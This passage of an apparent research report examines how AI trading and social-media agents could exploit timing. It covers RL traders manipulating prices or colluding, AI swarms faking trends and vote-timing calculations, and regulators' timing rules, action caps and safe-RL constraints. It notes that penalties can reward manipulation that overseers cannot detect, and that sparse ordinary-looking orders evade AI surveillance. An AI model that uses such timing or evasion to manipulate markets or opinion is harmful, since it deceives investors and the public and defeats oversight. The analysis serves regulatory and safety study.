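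Hall cited Dou and colleagues' finding that their simulated traders sometimes earned almost as much as a full cartel. He made clear that the rest of his argument was a thought experiment. He said the risks came from programs that firms might use in future, and that he wasn't seeing them in the market. A survey by the Dutch regulator had found that trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly for simple statistical predictions from features of the order book. The firms also thought reinforcement learning was promising.

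In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee itself adopted a version of the warning. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says that models acting with more autonomy might learn that stress events increase their profits and then act to make such events more likely, possibly without the human manager intending or noticing it.

The same document says that autonomous AI trading models "do not yet appear to be in widespread production", though firms were experimenting with them. Where firms already traded with neural networks, the systems mostly followed fixed rules and a person remained involved. One obstacle was data, because a program that decides what to trade, when and how much needs far more examples than one that only predicts a price. Another was that neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they trained on. In a 2024 survey covering all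 uses of AI in British finance, firms said 55 per cent of uses involved some automated decisions, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous.

It is hard to tell from public information how much this has changed by late 2026. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, and he still describes reinforcement learning in financial markets as a likely future development. Firms also have good reasons to keep a profitable method secret. The Bank's statement reports what its contacts told it at the time, and some firms may have changed their methods since then.

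Newer work looks at language models that trade. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market where language models act as portfolio managers. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026. According to the trade publication Central Banking, a European Central Bank paper found that language models and Q-learning traders both amplify market distress. Programs can amplify distress just by selling at the same time, as Hall feared Val would, so the finding needn't mean that any of them had learned to profit from it.

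Goldstein's planning traders made a rise in price larger, and Zhou's institution created its own cycles, but neither had the chance to make a crisis more likely and then profit from it, as in the Bank's scenario. That would be harder to learn, because crises are rare and a program needs many examples of an action and its reward. It might learn from simulated crises, but only if the simulation models their causes correctly.

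### How far the results carry over to real markets

Goldstein thinks experiments on AI traders are more reliable than experiments on people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, while a learning program has no information about whether the market is real. The rest of the market may still be unrealistic, though, and the same program will learn something else if other traders react differently.

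In most of these simulations, the traders being exploited react too little. Zhou's small traders keep following the price after nine rounds of losing money to the institution, and Byrd's second trader never stops believing the posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that learns, to find out when it would start to ignore the posts. The same strategies would probably earn less from people who catch on. The simulations are better evidence of what a learning agent will try when it has a weakness to exploit than of how many such weaknesses exist.

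Assuming constant depth also removes the holidays and quiet early mornings that an agent could exploit, when a strategy that barely pays on average might pay well. A thinner market might help less than expected, though, because each purchase would move the price further but the final sale would also be more expensive. In the formula that Tsaknaki and colleagues use, doubling θ and κ together doubles the expected profit of any given plan. Timing would then double the profit, a gain similar to those measured for the payment system.

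Most of the experiments also have only one manipulator, and a second one's behaviour would matter a great deal. Suppose that the agent in that model buys 0.07 units in each of 20 steps and that the impacts of different traders add up. A rival who sells 1.4 units just before the agent's final sale reduces the agent's expected profit by just under 30 per cent. A rival who sells 0.07 units at every step cancels the price rise and leaves the agent with a loss. Rivals who recognise the pattern early could therefore make manipulation unprofitable.

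In Dou and colleagues' market, the learners found it more profitable to cooperate. When noise was high, their cooperation depended on a shared flaw, and a single trader with a better algorithm could have taken advantage of the others' caution. This kind of collusion looks fragile because real firms compete to build better algorithms. Collusion based on punishment should hold up better against a clever newcomer, though it becomes harder to sustain as the number of speculators grows.

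None of the recent experiments penalised their agents for manipulation. An agent that maximises profit alone has no reason to avoid an illegal method, so its use of one doesn't show what it would do if it expected to be caught. Adding a penalty to the reward would discourage manipulation that the market's overseers can detect, but it would also reward the agent for finding methods they can't detect. Hall suggests training trading programs on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they value compliance itself or only avoid getting caught.

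Surveillance is improving too. PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank and Google Build AI Agents to Patrol Trading* relays a Bloomberg report from February 2026 that several banks were testing AI agents to monitor trading for misconduct. Such systems should have a good chance of catching the strategies these learners found, because buying at every step and then selling everything, or repeating a cycle nine times, leaves a regular pattern. An agent that placed a few ordinary-looking orders a year would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

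## One early vote and the timing of online controversies

An up-vote on a news site is about as small as a public action can be, but later voters can see it, and some may vote the same way. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much difference one vote makes.

The researchers worked with a site much like Reddit, where users post links, comment on them and vote comments up or down. From December 2010 to May 2011, they gave randomly chosen comments one up-vote or down-vote as soon as they appeared. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an up-vote, 1,942 received a down-vote and 95,290 received neither. Users then rated these comments 308,515 times. Since chance decided which comments got the extra vote, differences in quality can't explain why the groups were later rated differently.

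The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up as well. The final scores of these comments (up-votes minus down-votes) were 25 per cent higher on average than those of untreated comments. The paper's explanation, quoted in the LessWrong post *Meta*, is that readers didn't vote these comments down any more often than others, so nothing corrected the false initial vote and its effect built up.

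Down-votes worked differently. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed a false down-vote while others corrected it by voting the comment up. These reactions cancelled out, so an agent with one vote on this site could promote a comment but not suppress one.

MIT News reports that up-votes attracted more up-votes in discussions of politics, culture and society, and business, but that the researchers found no such effect in economics, IT, fun or general news. Each topic had fewer than 600 up-voted comments on average, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. Still, an agent that knew about this difference would do better to vote on comments about politics than on comments about IT.

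The 25 per cent increase amounts to less than one vote per comment, because the comments received only about three ratings each and their average score can't have been much above three. All the false votes came immediately after the comment was posted, so the experiment shows that an early vote has an effect, but not that a later one would have had less.

### Why an early vote should count for more

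Suppose a comment has one up-vote and one down-vote. Another up-vote raises the positive share from 50 to 67 per cent. If the comment already has 200 votes of each kind, another up-vote raises the share from 50 to only 50.1 per cent.

The long-run effect of an extra vote depends on how closely people follow earlier votes. In the extreme case, the chance that a new voter votes up equals the current share of up-votes, so the expected share stays where the extra vote left it. In a milder case, voters give equal weight to the current share and to their own opinions, which are evenly divided, so the chance of an up-vote is halfway between the current share and 50 per cent. The table gives the average number of additional up-votes that one extra vote produces among the next 1,000 voters.

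| How people vote | Extra vote cast after 2 others | Extra vote cast after 400 others | Gain from voting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the current share | 167 | 1.2 | 134 |
| They half follow it | 9 | 0.4 | 21 |
| They ignore it | 0 | 0 | none |

When people half follow the positive share, their own opinions gradually reduce the early vote's effect. After 1,000 more votes, the early vote has raised the share by only about one percentage point, compared with 17 at first. That is still about 20 times the effect of the later vote. On a real site the difference would be larger, because a late vote has fewer voters left to influence.

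Glenski and Weninger (2016) came closer to testing this in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. They ran a program on Reddit that gave random posts and comments an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, after a random delay of up to 60 minutes. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote. The post experiment covered 93,019 posts. The paper gives two figures for the number of comments, 96,486 and 128,316.

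The researchers expected immediate votes to have the largest effect. For posts, the delay generally made no significant difference to the average score. For comments, the effect of an up-vote faded, and after an hour it was no longer distinguishable from chance at the strict level they used.

One of the study's statistics gives a rough idea of the size of the difference. It is the largest gap, at any score, between the shares of up-voted and untreated items that finished at or below that score. For posts, the gap was 8.7 percentage points when the vote came immediately and 7.8 when it came an hour later. For comments, it fell from 4.3 points to 2.1, though not steadily. By this measure, the gain from timing was a factor of about 1.1 for posts and 2 for comments.

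Those gains are far below 21, but the experiment varied how long the vote was delayed, not how many votes had already been cast. Most Reddit posts in the sample finished with a score of two or less. A vote that arrived after an hour was probably still one of the first on many of them, so it may have had nearly as much influence as an immediate vote. A better test would have delayed the vote on some posts until a few hundred people had voted.

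### Ranking

Reddit also ranks posts by their votes, whereas the site that Muchnik and colleagues used listed comments by time. On a site that ranks by votes, a vote can also influence later votes by moving a post to where more people see it. Many sites give more weight to recent activity, so ten votes within ten minutes may lift a post onto the front page, while the same ten votes spread over a week would not. One vote matters most for a post just below the part of the list that people read.

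The LessWrong post predicted that the bias would be worse on sites that sort comments by popularity. The results from Reddit only partly support this prediction. Glenski and Weninger found that an up-vote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average, but found no significant increase in comments' average score. A down-vote lowered a post's score by 5 per cent and a comment's by 37 per cent.

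The large effect on comments may come from how Reddit displays them. By default it shows only the top 200, so in a long discussion one down-vote could hide a comment before anyone could correct the vote. If so, ranking by votes prevented the correction that protected comments on the other site.

The effect was also uneven across posts. Most stayed obscure with or without an up-vote. But up-voted posts were 8 per cent more likely than untreated ones to reach a score of 1,000, and 25 per cent more likely to reach 2,000. Few posts get that far, so chance may account for some of the difference. If the difference is real, an agent that could recognise promising posts would achieve much more with its votes than the researchers' program, which chose posts at random.

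### Early leads that last and early leads that fade

Early popularity can also arise by accident. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

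All eight worlds began with the same songs at zero downloads, yet different songs did well in each. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Success then became both more unequal and harder to predict, as expected if a good position attracts more downloads.

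In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested false popularity, which nobody had planted in these worlds. The researchers reversed the true ranking, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

This effect may not last. Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed earlier experiments that had given inferior options a large head start, and found that the better options gained ground in every one. He then ran a new experiment long enough for the results to settle, and the better option eventually won each time. An agent that wants a lasting change in opinion may therefore gain little from an early vote. But if it only needs a false claim to stay popular until an election or the close of trading, a correction afterwards does little to limit the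 damage.

Some early leads do become permanent. *The marginal majority effect*, by Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, attributes this to a sudden jump in the chance that people choose an option once it becomes more popular than its rival. If the jump is large enough to outweigh the difference in quality, the inferior option can stay ahead for good. Late votes usually matter little, but when two options are tied at 300 votes each, one more vote puts one of them ahead and can trigger this jump. Anyone watching can see the tie, but the next few votes may reverse the lead, so an agent couldn't rely on a single vote to settle the result.

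### False trends and AI swarms

People who want to fake popularity usually use more than one vote. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) studied groups of accounts that posted about the same topic in a short burst to push it onto Twitter's list of trends, then removed the evidence. They found more than 19,000 false trends and over 108,000 participating accounts, some of them stolen. These attacks accounted for at least 20 per cent of the top ten global trends.

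The attackers created a fragile moment with the burst instead of waiting for one. Posts that would have gone unnoticed over a month counted as a surge of public interest when they arrived together. A rate cap on each account does little against this if one operator controls thousands of accounts, so the cap has to apply to the operator. The figures measure only how well the attackers succeeded in reaching the list. A false trend can bring a claim to more people, as the outlets that repeated the tariff headline of April 2025 did, but those people may not believe it.

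AI could make such campaigns cheaper and harder to detect. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect swarms to map communities and follow trending topics so that they can "position for maximum impact". This forecast is based partly on capabilities that researchers have shown separately.

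Most of the forecast is about quantity rather than timing. Schroeder and colleagues worry about thousands of personas, millions of small tests to find the most persuasive wording, and accounts that shift a community's views by being present around the clock. An action cap on the whole swarm would prevent much of this. They contrast swarms with Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI would remove the limits on cost, pace and experimentation that held that campaign back. A tight cap would restore some of those limits, and the agent would depend much more on choosing its moments well.

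Several recent experiments put language models into simulated social networks, but none tested whether an AI account gains influence by choosing when to act. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) comes closest. It had two opposing campaigns spread a fixed budget of influence over time among 30 language-model agents. The best schedule depended on the opponent. One side did better when it avoided its rival's timing, while the other did better when it matched a rival that concentrated its effort early or late. But the researchers set the schedules in advance and picked recipients at random, so neither campaign could respond to what was happening in the network.

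*IO Factory* (2026) compared simulations of 10,000 civilians with and without 1,000 AI operators, but it did not compare campaigns that differed only in their timing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a version of the music experiment in which language models saw how often earlier ones had recommended each item. The experiment tested whether popular items became more popular as a result, and no agent in it tried to choose a good time to start a cascade.

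*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) covers 32,000 active accounts on Chirper.ai, a social platform whose users are all language models. The accounts chose their own actions and could look up trending posts and reply to them, so they could join a controversy as it grew. The study was observational and didn't measure whether better timing gave them more influence.

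### Predicting which posts will grow

An agent can gain from this only if it can tell in advance where a vote or post will matter, and there are good reasons to doubt that it can. In the music experiment, the eight worlds started with the same songs under the same conditions, and their audiences differed only by chance, yet they produced different hits. Salganik and colleagues conclude that social influence limits prediction in a way that no amount of skill or information can overcome. If they are right, a more capable AI would face the same limit. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) also found much of the outcome unpredictable.

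This is a strong objection to the premise that an agent can tell how much a small action will matter before taking it. The objection is strongest when the agent tries to pick the next big controversy before anyone has reacted to it.

Prediction becomes easier once people have begun to react. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) examined photos that people had shared repeatedly. Copies of the same photo spread to very different extents, which fits the results of the music experiment. But after seeing the first few reshares of each copy, the researchers could predict well which one would spread furthest. Their predictions became more accurate as they saw more reshares.

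*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated the spread of four posts through networks of 1,000 language-model agents. A post's final reach depended strongly on its content and the shape of the network, as did the fraction of agents that had to start sharing it for it to spread widely. An agent that knew the content and the network's shape could avoid posts and networks where a few early shares have no chance of starting a cascade. It is unclear how well this applies to people.

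An agent also doesn't need to predict the final result to know when a vote will have a large effect. In the example where voters follow the current share, nobody can say whether a new comment will end up popular, but the third vote still moves its expected share by 17 percentage points. The agent can see how many votes have been cast but not how many will follow, and it loses some influence by waiting to find out.

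Waiting may still be worthwhile. Suppose that one new post in 100 attracts another 1,000 votes, that the agent cares only about those posts, and that voters half follow the current share of up-votes. An up-vote on a random post with two votes yields nine more up-votes if the post grows, or 0.09 on average. Suppose instead that the agent waits until posts have ten evenly divided votes, and that 30 per cent of the posts it picks grow. A vote on one that grows yields only about 4.4 more up-votes, but the average across all its picks is 1.3, about 14 times as much as before. Even if only one in ten of its picks grew, the agent would do nearly five times as well as by voting early at random.

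A more general calculation shows how errors in prediction reduce the gain from timing. Suppose that the logarithm of leverage follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the agent sees a signal, also on a bell curve, whose correlation with that logarithm is r. The agent acts at the fraction q of moments with the strongest signals. Then

gain from timing = Φ(rσ − z) / q,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability q. The square of r is the share of the variation in (log) leverage that the agent can predict. With σ at 1.5, perfect prediction and one action per 100 moments, the gain is about 20, close to the 18 in the earlier Pareto example.

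| Share of variation predicted | Gain when acting at 1 moment in 100 | Gain when acting at 1 moment in 1,000 | Effect lost when the budget falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 56 | 73% |
| Half | 10 | 21 | 79% |
| A quarter | 5.7 | 9.6 | 83% |
| A tenth | 3.2 | 4.5 | 86% |
| None | 1 | 1 | 90% |

An agent that predicts only a quarter of the variation still has nearly six times the effect of one that acts at random. But poor prediction makes a tighter cap more effective, as it did for the earlier agent that could recognise only the top tenth of moments. If an agent predicts only a tenth of the variation, cutting its budget by 90 per cent leaves it with 14 per cent of its effect, compared with 27 per cent under perfect prediction.

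These gains assume that leverage varies widely. Nobody has measured its spread for votes or posts, and the only direct test of delay, on Reddit, found gains by a factor of about one to two. If the spread, σ, were 0.5 instead of 1.5, perfect prediction would multiply the effect of one action per 100 moments by about 3.4, and predicting a quarter of the variation would multiply it by about 1.9. A regulator could offset a gain of 1.9 by cutting the agent's action budget roughly in half.

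## Trading rules that restrict when a permitted action may be taken

A company may buy its own shares and an executive may sell some, but the timing of these trades can do harm. The company can push up its share price by buying just before the market closes, and the executive can sell just before bad news comes out. Financial regulators have dealt with such problems for decades, mostly by restricting when these trades may be made.

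### Share buybacks near the close

A buyback adds to the demand for a company's shares and may raise their price. Manipulating the price is illegal, but it is hard to tell manipulation from an ordinary buyback. In 1982 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore adopted Rule 10b-18, a *safe harbour*. A company that meets its conditions isn't liable for manipulation solely because of how, when, at what price or in what quantity it bought. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purchases of certain equity securities by the issuer and others* (2022) sets four conditions for each day:

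- Volume: purchases may not exceed 25 per cent of the stock's average daily trading over the previous four calendar weeks.
- Price: the company may not pay more than the highest independent bid or the last independent trade price, whichever is higher.
- Manner: the company must use only one broker or dealer for the purchases it solicits.
- Time: the company may not make the opening purchase or buy in the last 30 minutes before the close. For heavily traded stocks (at least $1 million a day and $150 million of shares in public hands), only the last 10 minutes are off limits.

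A company that misses one condition loses its protection for the whole day. It may still buy outside the safe harbour without being presumed to be manipulating the price.

A volume limit alone would not prevent most of the trading that the time condition prevents. Suppose a million shares trade on an average day, so the company may buy 250,000. If other investors trade 100,000 shares in the last ten minutes, the company could buy all 250,000 then, two and a half times as much as everyone else trades. The same purchases would be much less noticeable if they were spread over the day. The SEC (2003) explained that investors treat trading at the opening and near the close as a sign of the strength of demand and the current value of the stock. These moments can therefore be sensitive even when many people are trading.

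The price condition stops the company from driving the price up through its own purchases. The company's last purchase doesn't count as an independent price, so the company can't pay a little more each time and use each purchase to justify the next. A similar condition would have made it harder for the trading agents to push prices up in small steps, as they learned to do, because somebody else would have had to pay the higher price first.

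However, the time condition covers only the moments the SEC listed. The volume limit depends on trading over the past four weeks, not on trading that day, so if only 500,000 shares change hands on a holiday, the company in the example may account for half of them.

The volume limit also has an exception for large block purchases. Until the SEC changed the rule in 2003, these didn't count towards the limit at all, although block trades made up about half of all market activity. A company may still make one block purchase a week, with no maximum size, if it buys nothing else under the rule that day. The company therefore has an action budget of one large purchase a week and can choose the day, but the time and price conditions still apply.

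The rule is also stricter after a company announces a merger, because the company may want to support its share price until the target's shareholders vote. During that period, the rule generally limits protected daily purchases to the company's daily average over the previous three months, if that is below the usual 25 per cent limit. Some all-cash deals are exempt because the share price doesn't affect what the buyer pays.

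### Trading plans made in advance

Executives often know things about their companies that investors don't. Trading on such inside information is illegal, which makes it hard for them to sell shares even for ordinary reasons. Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000, gives them a defence if they commit to a trade before learning the information.

According to eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, an executive can fix the amount, price and date of trades in advance, set a written formula or computer program to determine them, or hand all influence over the trades to someone who doesn't have the inside information. The trades may then go ahead even if the executive later learns something important.

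Unlike the buyback rule, Rule 10b5-1 allows trades at sensitive moments. *How Effective Is SEC Rule 10b5-1 In Deterring Insider Trading?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a study by Fich, Parrino and Tran of 13,930 sales by chief executives between 2013 and 2020. Sales under 10b5-1 plans were more likely in the 40 trading days before a quarterly earnings announcement and less likely in the 40 days after it. This timing is harmless if the executive knew nothing useful when the plan began.

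Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021) found signs in *Gaming the System* that some executives had inside information when they adopted their trading plans. They examined 20,595 plans that produced $105.3 billion of sales between January 2016 and May 2020. The old rule had no waiting period, and 39 per cent of plans began trading within 60 days of adoption. About 1 per cent began the same day.

When the first sale came within 30 days, the stock did 2.5 per cent worse than others in its industry over the next six months, compared with 1.5 per cent worse when the sale came after 30 to 60 days. Beyond 60 days, there was no sign in the full sample that executives were avoiding losses. But executives whose plans had only one trade avoided losses however long the wait, and when the wait was short, the stock fell by an average of 4 per cent relative to its industry after the sale. These averages don't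 prove that any particular executive used inside information, as Larcker and colleagues acknowledge.

The average advantage was modest on most individual sales but large in total. The median sale within 30 days was worth $573,000, so a fall of 2.5 per cent would have cost its seller about $14,000. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, cite a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that insiders who sold within 60 days of adopting a plan made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months.

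Executives could also profit from a plan they had adopted honestly, because they could cancel it after learning inside information. Suppose a drug company executive plans to sell shares at $100 just before the results of a trial. The price will rise to $130 if the trial succeeds and fall to $70 if it fails, and each is equally likely. If the plan is binding, the executive gets $100 a share. But an executive who learns the result early and can cancel will sell later at $130 if the news is good, and let the planned sale go ahead at $100 if it is bad. That averages $115 a share, the same as an executive with no plan would get by illegally using the inside information to choose when to sell.

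Executives could get a similar choice by adopting several plans. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) describes insiders who set up overlapping plans and then cancelled the less profitable ones.

### What changed after the 2022 reform

The reform took effect on 27 February 2023. Directors and senior officers now have to wait until 90 days after adopting a plan or two business days after the company files its results for that quarter, whichever is later, but no more than 120 days. An executive who adopts a plan on 1 February 2026, at a company that files its first-quarter results on 8 May, has to wait until 12 May. Other people have to wait 30 days, but companies buying their own shares have no waiting period.

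The waiting period is meant to outlast the inside information. An executive who knows that this quarter's results are bad can't sell under a new plan until investors know it too. But if the executive knows about a problem that will stay secret for a year, the wait doesn't remove the advantage. Adopting a plan with that knowledge is still illegal, and directors and officers must now certify that they have no inside information. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether that's true, though.

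The reform also restricts overlapping plans and allows only one single-trade plan in twelve months, apart from certain sales to cover taxes. Changing the amount, price or timing of a planned trade counts as ending the plan and adopting a new one, with a new waiting period. According to SEC staff guidance reproduced by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025), cancelling even one trade ends the plan.

Kim and colleagues found that these changes cut the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adoption from 31.1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Plan sales also became less likely to come before bad earnings news, and share prices fell less after the sales. The effect was concentrated among companies whose executives had often sold soon after adopting a plan.

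Some of the opportunistic timing moved to sales outside the plans. Insiders who had often sold soon after adopting a plan reduced their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than other insiders did. They made far fewer sales under plans, while their other sales stayed about level, so most of the abuse seems to have stopped rather than moved outside the plans. But their sales outside plans still showed signs of opportunism.

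*Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (2025), which examines 158,000 sales, also concludes that the reform closed the loopholes, but it finds no decline in executives' abnormal returns. It suggests that executives may have moved their opportunistic trades to the edge of what the new rule permits, or that many may have policed themselves before the reform. Both studies find that quick trades became rare, but whether executives now profit less from inside information is still disputed.

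Even the improvement that Kim and colleagues found may not come entirely from the waiting period. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, point out that companies were tightening their own policies at the same time, often on their lawyers' advice. Many companies require a lawyer's approval before an executive adopts, changes or ends a plan. If those checks caused much of the improvement, copying the waiting period without them would achieve less.

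*Insider Abstention and Rule 10b5-1 Plans* (2023) calls cancellation the "one significant problem" that the reform left. The drug company executive can still cancel the plan, wait for the good news to become public and then sell without one. The new waiting period doesn't delay this sale, because the executive no longer needs a plan's protection. Executives must now act in good faith throughout a plan, and companies must disclose cancellations in their quarterly filings, which may deter some people. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after the cancellations disclosed since the reform. They lacked comprehensive earlier data, so they can't say whether such cancellations have become less common.

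An insider can also keep the scheduled trading date and influence the conditions around it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025) notes that executives can manage reported earnings before a scheduled sale to get a better price. A fixed date may make this easier to plan. Advance commitment works best when the person committing has little influence over conditions on the day.

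Late reporting also lets insiders choose a date. They could once report gifts of stock long after making them, which let them backdate a gift to a day when the price was high and claim a larger tax benefit. Once a reform required prompt reporting, prices no longer fell after the reported gift dates.

Prosecutors can still bring charges when someone adopts a plan dishonestly. In June 2024 a jury convicted Terren Peizer, the former head of a health care company, in what Mondaq (2024) calls the first criminal insider trading case based entirely on a 10b5-1 plan. According to Law360's *3 Ways to Lower Insider Trading Risk After First 10b5-1 Case*, the government alleged that he avoided more than $12.7 million in losses by selling before the stock fell more than 44 per cent. He had adopted his plans before the reform.

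### Smaller positions near delivery

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. As that date approaches, a large holding can let one trader *squeeze* the others. Suppose sellers can get 1,000 truckloads of grain to the delivery point in time, but one trader holds contracts to receive 1,500. Some sellers can't deliver and have to buy back their contracts at whatever price the trader demands. Three months earlier, the same holding would have given the trader much less power, because sellers would have had time to bring in more grain.

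US regulators limit positions more tightly near delivery. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sets its delivery-month limits at or below 25 per cent of the estimated supply available for delivery. Under the limits it adopted in 2020, a speculator can hold up to 57,800 Chicago corn contracts in total, but only 1,200 that are about to expire. For the main US crude oil contract, the limit falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the last few days of trading. Businesses that use futures to offset commercial risks can get exemptions.

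These limits reduce the permitted position size as leverage rises. If each corn contract gives its holder up to 48 times as much power near delivery, the lower limit cancels the increase. The limits can be timed this way because everybody knows the delivery date long in advance.

A market may still become fragile for other reasons. On 20 April 2020, when storage for oil was running out, the expiring US crude contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel, even though the exchange already limited positions near delivery. Limiting each trader's position doesn't create storage space or stop many traders from trying to close their positions at once.

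### Halts and price bands

A circuit breaker stops trading when the market falls by a set amount. US exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. They close for the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

Exchanges also set price bands for individual stocks. For most large companies, the bands are normally 5 per cent above and below the average price over the last five minutes. If trading stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses it for five minutes. A pause gives buyers time to arrive and lets people check a rumour before they trade on it.

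Market-wide halts would not have stopped either of the false news shocks described earlier. The fall after the Associated Press tweet was far short of the threshold, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also interrupt a great deal of ordinary trading. The tariff headline raised prices, and the market-wide breakers respond only to falls.

The prospect of a halt may also make people sell sooner. If the index is down 6 per cent and trading will stop at 7, someone who needs cash that day has a reason to sell at once. Those sales can bring the halt closer and alarm others. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

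China's experience in January 2016 fits this explanation. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January. On the 7th, it reached the second threshold about two minutes after trading resumed, and the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the breaker on 8 January, after four trading days.

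The timing suggests that the breaker may have added to the selling, but investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency, and shares kept falling for most of the month without the breaker. In March 2020, the US market hit its first threshold, a 7 per cent fall, on four days but never reached the second, at 13 per cent. The first two thresholds were six percentage points apart in the US and only two in China, so the design of a breaker may matter more than whether a market has one.

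A circuit breaker also creates a publicly known threshold at which a small action can have a large effect. When the S&P 500 is down 6.9 per cent, sales that lower it by another 0.1 percentage points halt trading across the whole market. An agent that wanted to cause a halt could wait for such a moment, while an agent trying to keep prices falling would avoid pushing the index to the threshold.

After some market-wide halts, the buyback rule lifts its restrictions on the timing of purchases and raises the volume limit from 25 to 100 per cent of average trading. The SEC wanted companies to be able to add to demand during a severe fall. A purchase that might mislead investors on a calm afternoon may be useful in a crash. But the rule counts only halts of 30 minutes or more, so of the current automatic halts, only the one triggered by a 20 per cent fall would normally qualify.

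### Breeden's proposal for AI trading

On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether AI trading might need guardrails of this kind, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that AI agents might amplify volatility if they responded alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drifted from what people had intended.

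Breeden said the simulations in Project Logos could explore this question, along with whether AI agents' objectives could include public policy goals, but she announced no policy. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made the idea sound closer to a plan than it was. Breeden also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. As of early October 2026, the Bank doesn't appear to have published a design for such a mechanism.

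Any design would have to specify what triggers the switch. A fall in prices is easy to detect, but its cause may not be. During the Citigroup crash, even the firm's own monitoring teams failed to identify its order as the cause while prices were falling. A switch that stopped only AI traders would have to identify the cause faster, and it might make the market thinner if those traders were supplying many of the standing orders.

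### What each rule removes

| What the rule removes | Example | What the regulator has to know | Where the choice of moment can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive moments | Buybacks at the opening and near the close | Which moments are sensitive | To fragile moments not on the list |
| Discretion over timing | Executives' trading plans | How long inside information stays useful | To adopting or cancelling the plan, or trading outside it |
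| Size at sensitive moments | Position limits near delivery | When leverage rises, and roughly how much | To fragile periods that aren't on the calendar |
| The fragile state itself | Circuit breakers and price bands | The state of the market as it changes | To just before the threshold |

Removing discretion is the only approach here that doesn't require the regulator to recognise fragile moments. If a trader has no useful information about the future when setting a schedule, and can't later change it or influence conditions on the chosen dates, the expected gain from timing is one. Experience with Rule 10b5-1 shows that each of these conditions is hard to enforce.

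Commitment also prevents helpful responses. A company that has fixed its purchases in advance can't buy more when a crash makes extra buyers useful. The other three approaches leave traders more freedom on ordinary days, but they depend on the regulator identifying the dangerous days.

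## What reinforcement-learning constraints guarantee when the agent picks its moment

Financial regulators mostly claim that their rules make abuse harder, while researchers in *safe reinforcement learning*, who train agents to earn rewards within safety limits, often prove that an agent will stay within its limit. Such a proof covers only the quantity they chose to limit. If that quantity is the size or number of actions, an agent can obey the limit and still save its actions for a market panic.

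Their standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It gives every action a in every state s a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward r(s, a). The agent looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over everything that might happen, the sums run over the time steps t, and d is the limit. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, apply a version of this to a simulated robot. It earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 at each step on which it exceeds about 3.2 metres per second. The cost may depend on the state, as it does here, but an action cap corresponds to a cost that ignores it.

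### The price of one more action

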